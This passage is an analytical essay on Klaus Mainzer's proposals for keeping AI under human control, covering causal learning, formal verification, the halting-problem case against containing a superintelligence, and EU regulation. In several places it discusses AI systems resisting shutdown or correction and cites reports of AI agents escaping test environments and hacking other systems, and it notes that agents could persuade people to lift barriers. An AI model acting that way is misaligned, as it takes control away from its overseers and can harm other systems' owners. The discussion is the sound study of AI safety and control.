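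This argument doesn't depend on consciousness, so a choice between complex systems and conscious machines leaves out a third case, which Mainzer's working definition of intelligence covers only in part. A system that solves problems by itself must also find the intermediate steps by itself, and avoiding shutdown could be one of them. The more independent a system is in Mainzer's sense, the more such steps it chooses without human approval. But the definition takes the problem as given and has no criterion for whether the goal is right, so a system that pursues the wrong goal independently and efficiently counts as highly intelligent.

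The flash crash was also partly a case of the wrong goal. Von Wendt cites a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that if a system's goal omits a variable people care about, the system may push that variable to an extreme. The selling program's goal omitted the price, which went to an extreme. The program had no plan that a pause could upset, so a five-second pause was enough to break the loop. A system of the kind Bostrom describes, however, would foresee the pause and try to prevent it.

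Mainzer could reply that his warning about algorithms running out of control covers more than markets and power grids, since in his introduction it directly follows the statement that even a superintelligence would be subject to the laws of logic, mathematics and physics. But those laws do not stop a system from pursuing a harmful goal, and complexity theory does not explain why it would resist correction. He needs Bostrom's argument, or one like it, to supplement his own. This gap matters now because Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026.

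### Other German views

In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist besser als natürliche Dummheit*, a 2015 interview with Computerwoche, Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, called it science fiction to claim that AI could become independent and threaten humanity. He said that machines had not even reached preschool level in everyday intelligence and that no AI system could teach a child to ride a bicycle. He based this argument on the technology of the time, and progress in language models has since weakened it considerably.

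Wahlster's list of real risks has aged better. It includes programming errors, criminal misuse and cyberattacks that go unnoticed because the software is so complex. He also thought people should not carry out a machine's recommendation, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power station, if they do not understand its explanation. In practice, he and Mainzer worry about many of the same things. However, Wahlster's rule does not help in a market where trades happen faster than anyone can read an explanation.

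Ritter did not rule out that machines might make themselves independent, but in 2016 he considered it fantasy for now. He told Lenzen that if he and his colleagues accidentally locked a fly in the laboratory when they left, it would still be the most complex creature in the room. He preferred to speak of surprises rather than dangers. He speculated that a society of humans and machines might even deal better with problems such as climate change if people managed to equip superintelligent systems with ethics. Bostrom's problem remains, because nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

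Von Wendt is the most worried of the three. He regards uncontrollable AI as a risk to humanity's existence and fears that the critical phase could begin before 2030. In 2024 he did not yet count language models such as GPT-4 as agents, because they did not make long-term plans and pursue them systematically. He sees the main danger in general systems and no danger of this kind in specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

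Mainzer worries first about systems that von Wendt's argument largely leaves aside. A trading program is as specialised as AlphaFold, but it acts in a market full of other programs, so its effects can spread well beyond its task. The harm in 2010 was far smaller than the extinction von Wendt fears. Both concerns apply to one of von Wendt's scenarios, in which an AI spreads through the technical infrastructure like a virus and nobody can remove it. A society that cannot run its power grid without algorithms could not simply switch off the infrastructure to get rid of the AI.

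## How Mainzer wants people to keep control

People who cannot switch off the algorithms they depend on need another way to control them. Mainzer proposes a technical method, proving that AI programs are safe before anyone uses them, and a social one, building human aims into technology from the start.

### Networks that nobody can trace

In *Grenzen der KI* (2025), Mainzer concludes that neural networks work, but people cannot understand and control in detail what happens inside them. A network can have millions of artificial neurons and billions of connections. Statistical physics can describe the behaviour of the whole, much as it describes the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. But it cannot identify the connections responsible for a particular wrong answer, so the network remains a black box.

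Mainzer wants people to keep control mainly because of responsibility. In a May 2019 lecture, which appears in Rust and Mainzer's *Die Zukunft der Medizin* (2020), he asked who is responsible when a self-driving car has an accident. He said nobody can settle the legal and ethical questions until people can clearly tell causes from effects, so basic research on machine learning has to come before ethics and law.

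This goes too far, because under German law the keeper of a car is generally liable for the damage it does, and the victim need not prove that anyone was at fault. Courts have also never had to examine a driver's brain. But liability only settles who pays, and an engineer who wants to prevent the next accident has to know why the car did not brake.

### From correlations to causes

Mainzer blames part of the problem on the way machines learn. In statistical learning, an algorithm uses pairs of inputs and outputs to estimate a property of the unknown random process behind them, such as the average output for a given input, on the assumption that the same process produced every pair. Causal learning tries to find a model of causes and effects, which also predicts what happens when someone intervenes.

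His example is a substance that correlates with the shrinking of tumours. He says the correlation does not guarantee that the substance is an effective drug, because its effectiveness depends on the laws of tumour growth and biochemistry. As an invented example, suppose that small tumours shrink in 80 per cent of patients and large ones in 20 per cent, whether or not the patients take the substance, and that doctors mostly give it to patients with small tumours. The substance would then correlate with shrinking tumours even though it has no effect on them.

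| | Small tumours | Large tumours | Tumours that shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with the substance | 90 | 10 | 74 |
| 100 patients without it | 10 | 90 | 26 |

A statistical algorithm correctly finds that tumours shrink far more often in patients who take the substance. But a doctor who gives it to everyone achieves nothing. If doctors chose at random who gets it, about half the tumours would shrink in each group and the correlation would disappear.

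In the slides *From Proof Theory to Machine Learning*, Mainzer uses structural causal models to make the difference precise. Such a model has one equation for each quantity, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance:

- size = N₁
- substance = f(size, N₂)
- shrinking = g(size, N₃)

The last equation does not include the substance, so giving the substance has no effect on shrinking. Drawing lots replaces the second equation with a coin toss and leaves the other two unchanged.

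Mainzer explains that an algorithm can only find such equations in data if it makes further assumptions. If effects are proportional to their causes and the disturbances follow a bell curve, the data do not generally determine which quantity causes which. With two quantities, an equation that runs from the first to the second fits exactly as well as one that runs the other way. If the effects are nonlinear and the disturbances are simply added on, the direction can be proved from the data. These results also assume that the disturbances are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes. If the hospital had not recorded the size of the tumours, this assumption would be false and the algorithm could wrongly conclude that the substance works.

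Mainzer accepts that causal learning needs such assumptions and experiments to test them. He said in 2019 that much research remained before software could find a causal explanation in biochemical data by itself. He is right that more data of the same kind would not have helped the doctor.

But causal learning doesn't explain how a black-box network reaches its output. Mainzer tends to treat the causes of a tumour's growth and the causes of a network's output together, although they are different. A network could have learned a correct causal model of tumours while nobody could trace how it reached a particular diagnosis. A short program that anyone can read could still rely on a misleading correlation. Doctors need the causal model to choose a treatment, and investigators need to trace the program to explain its mistakes.

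### Tests, proofs and specifications

Mainzer wants proofs that the program itself is correct. In the lecture, he recalls a radiation machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between 1985 and 1987, as well as the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and the failures of the Boeing 737 Max. He says many companies test only samples to save time and money. A test can find an error but cannot rule out others. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

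Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification in all cases. Engineers can write the proof with a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step. Mainzer likes to work with Coq, a French proof assistant. He describes a scale of methods from careless testing to proof. Model-based testing lies between the two. A tool generates inputs from a model of the design and fails the program as soon as it produces an output that the model forbids.

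A specification states exactly what a program must do. If the program sorts a list of numbers, its output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input. If the engineer leaves the second requirement out of the specification, a program that always returns an empty list can still be proved correct.

"Drives safely" is much harder to write down. A car must not hit pedestrians, but its program receives only pixels and other sensor readings. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers train a network on examples instead. Martin Leucker makes this objection more generally in *Formal verification of neural networks*. He argues that machine learning is popular because no formal specification exists for its tasks, so traditional verification does not fit. People first have to turn their informal requirements into formal ones.

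The 737 Max illustrates the difficulty, although Mainzer cites it in favour of verification. When a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, the control software pushed the nose down, largely as its designers had intended. A proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented the crashes, because the specification was wrong.

Engineers can still specify some properties of networks. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a network give a wrong answer, and a group at KU Eichstätt-Ingolstadt is looking for ways to build networks that are provably robust against this. A typical requirement is that the network give the same answer for every image that differs from a given image by at most a small amount. A proof of this covers infinitely many images, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, and it applies only near the chosen image.

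Mainzer argues that engineers can in principle verify networks because digital networks are equivalent to automata, which they can describe in the proof assistant Coq. His detailed example is a switch that directs data from four inputs to four outputs. The proof compares an automaton for the circuit's structure with another for its intended behaviour, and shows that both always produce the same output. Engineers can write the second automaton because they know exactly what a switch should do. For a network that recognises pedestrians, they have only the automaton for its structure.

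He also admits that proof assistants have had few practical uses, among them a metro line in Paris, and do not cope with the growing complexity of industrial software. He still wants practitioners to combine safety-critical machine learning with causal learning and proof assistants, even if they find this laborious. The aim is to find out whether and how people can certify AI programs before they "let them loose on humanity".

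### ChatGPT and the proofs of 2026

Mainzer argues for this combination partly by criticizing language models. He calls ChatGPT a stochastic machine that recombines patterns from its training texts, and writes that it produces computer programs only by guessing and imitating stored fragments.

Mainzer's claim that ChatGPT cannot do the simplest mathematics, such as deciding whether a number is prime, is easy to test. To find out whether 97 is prime, it is enough to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, because at least one of them would divide it evenly if it were not prime. None does, so 97 is prime. Early versions of ChatGPT often answered such questions without writing out the divisions, and got many wrong. The chapter appeared in 2025 but describes the version released on 30 November 2022. By 2025, newer models could write out the steps, or write and run a short program to do the divisions.

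Much stronger evidence against the claim came in October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof assistant Lean followed a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result implies two other central conjectures in analysis.

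In the same month, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups of symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

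These results refute Mainzer's verdict on language models but support his proposal. A learning system searched for the proofs, and a proof assistant checked them. It hardly matters whether the system "only guesses", because a proof that passes every check is correct however it was found. The work on finite simple groups also weakens the objection that proof assistants cannot handle large tasks. If AI makes formal proofs cheap, companies lose one of their main reasons for testing only samples.

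However, Lean checked the proofs, not the networks that found them. Nobody knows in detail how those networks work, and the next proof from the same network could be wrong. Mathematicians can accept this because Lean would reject a wrong proof. They can state the theorem precisely in advance and wait for the check. A self-driving car has no theorem to check a turn of the steering wheel against, and it has to act within a fraction of a second.

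Software lies between mathematics and driving. An AI system can write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and people can then use the program without trusting or understanding the system that wrote it. They still have to write the specification, or at least make sure it describes what they want.

Mainzer may have changed his mind since 2025 about what AI can do. The summary of the third edition of his book, published in August 2026, describes AI as more than statistical optimisation of data and adds that it "is beginning to explain and make decisions". Nothing in the summary withdraws his demand for verification, which would be at least as important for machines that make decisions.

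### What no checker can decide

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues use the theory of computation to argue that people could not control a superintelligence. They imagine a containment algorithm that simulates an AI system and stops it if its behaviour would harm people, but no such algorithm can work for all programs.

The reason is the halting problem. For any program P, one can build a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if and only if P stops. An algorithm that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore always tell whether a program stops, which is impossible. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Computer Scientists* (2021), co-author Iyad Rahwan explained that the algorithm might never finish, and its users would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already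 stopped the harmful AI.

The study does not establish the press release's claim that it would be "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. A similar theorem, proved by the logician Henry Rice, says that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly. Programmers have nevertheless proved that particular sorting programs are correct. They choose a program for which they can find a proof and don't need to judge all the others.

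People could treat AI systems in the same way. A checker may return "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and its users can refuse to run any program not marked "safe". They will reject some harmless programs, but they will not run a harmful one as long as the checker is sound and the specification covers the harm. Engineers can also make programs easier to check, for example by allowing only loops with a fixed maximum number of rounds, so that every program must stop.

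This reply fits Mainzer's proposal, since he wants to certify particular programs and himself stresses that no procedure works for all of them. It doesn't show that anyone could build a superintelligence that is easy to check. A network that processes one image performs a fixed number of steps, so the halting problem does not arise. It can arise when an agent runs for a long time, stores notes and writes new programs. Yet even for the single image, the checker would need a formal definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues can assume such a definition, because their result holds even with one. In practice, the lack of a definition is likely to stop a checker long before the halting problem does.

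### AI as a service to people

A proof cannot determine what people should specify. For that, Mainzer proposes technology design (*Technikgestaltung*), his term for building social, legal and ethical aims into a technology from the start. He contrasts it with technology assessment, in which developers do as they like and others evaluate the consequences at the end, when it may be too late. He says nobody can plan innovation, but governments can set incentives for the results they want. Ethics would then encourage the right innovations instead of slowing innovation down. He compares this to the social market economy, in which the state sets a framework for competition.

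Mainzer's ethical standard is that AI must prove itself as a service to people. In 2025 he based this on human dignity and autonomy, which democratic constitutions protect as basic rights. In the earlier lecture, he called dignity the highest axiom of parliamentary democracy and also asked for stronger human judgement, so that algorithms do not get out of control.

The standard clearly rules out some systems, such as one that secretly manipulates the people it is supposed to help. It is less useful when people's interests conflict. A program that allocates hospital beds may shorten the average wait while making one patient wait longer, and both the hospital and the other patients could call it a good service. The standard is also in tension with Mainzer's definition of intelligence, under which a system that leaves fewer decisions to people is more intelligent, other things being equal. Someone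 who takes human autonomy seriously will sometimes have to prefer the less intelligent system, and Mainzer gives no rule for deciding when.

### Europe between its rivals

Mainzer expects AI to decide a global contest between social systems. In his account, Silicon Valley companies ultimately want a successful business model. He describes China as putting collective harmony and state security first, and as planning to collect data on all its citizens and rate them centrally. He wants Europe to take its own position, based on the human rights proclaimed by the French Revolution. In *Challenges for Europe*, Mainzer (2022) made sustainable innovation and human rights the motto of his presidency of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts.

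The three-way division is too simple. American citizens have constitutional rights too, and China's social credit system has consisted more of local schemes and blacklists than of a single score for everybody. Europe can also hardly design a technology that others develop. The European Academy of Sciences and Arts itself named Asia and the USA as the leading centres of AI in *Conference Towards AGI* (2026), its announcement of an online meeting for October 2026. It also wrote, without quoting Mainzer, that a country's independence and prosperity depend crucially on its level of AI development.

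European governments have drawn a similar conclusion. The *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) calls for the ability to act independently and choose freely among technical solutions while preserving democratic values. Rahwan also says in hpd's interview *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026) that Europe must use its "Sputnik moment".

A race to catch up could undermine careful design. Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both take their time. If only one hurries, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. If both hurry, each earns 1. Each developer earns more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and earn 1 instead of 3. With a penalty of more than 1 for hurrying, each does better by taking its time. This supports Mainzer's belief in incentives, but only if the penalty applies to both developers and the authorities can tell who hurried.

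The European Union (EU) now has some power to impose such penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). They apply to models offered in Europe, including those from American and Chinese companies. They may not cover everything that happens before a model is offered. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers consider testing exempt as research, even when an agent escapes the test environment and hacks other systems.

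The black box is also a problem for inspectors. Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, the new managing director of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, called on American technology companies to open their black boxes and proposed an authority to test their systems, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Managerin an Techbosse* (2026). Companies can end their secrecy by handing over a model's weights and training data, but inspectors would then have billions of numbers whose combined effect they could not trace either.

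This limits technology design as well. Engineers design a bridge part by part, but for a network they choose only the structure, the training data and the training goal. The network's behaviour results from the training and may differ from what they intended. Good aims at the start do not help if the finished system pursues something else, and the kind of system Bostrom fears would also resist correction.

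Verification could help here in a more modest way than Mainzer hopes. Engineers can often specify what the software around a network must never allow, even though they may be unable to specify what the network itself should do in every situation. A small program could block every payment above a set limit, or every connection from a test environment to the internet, and a proof assistant could check that it always does so. The agents that escaped from their test environments got past barriers of this general kind. Proofs would make such barriers harder to break, but would not stop an agent from persuading a person to open them.
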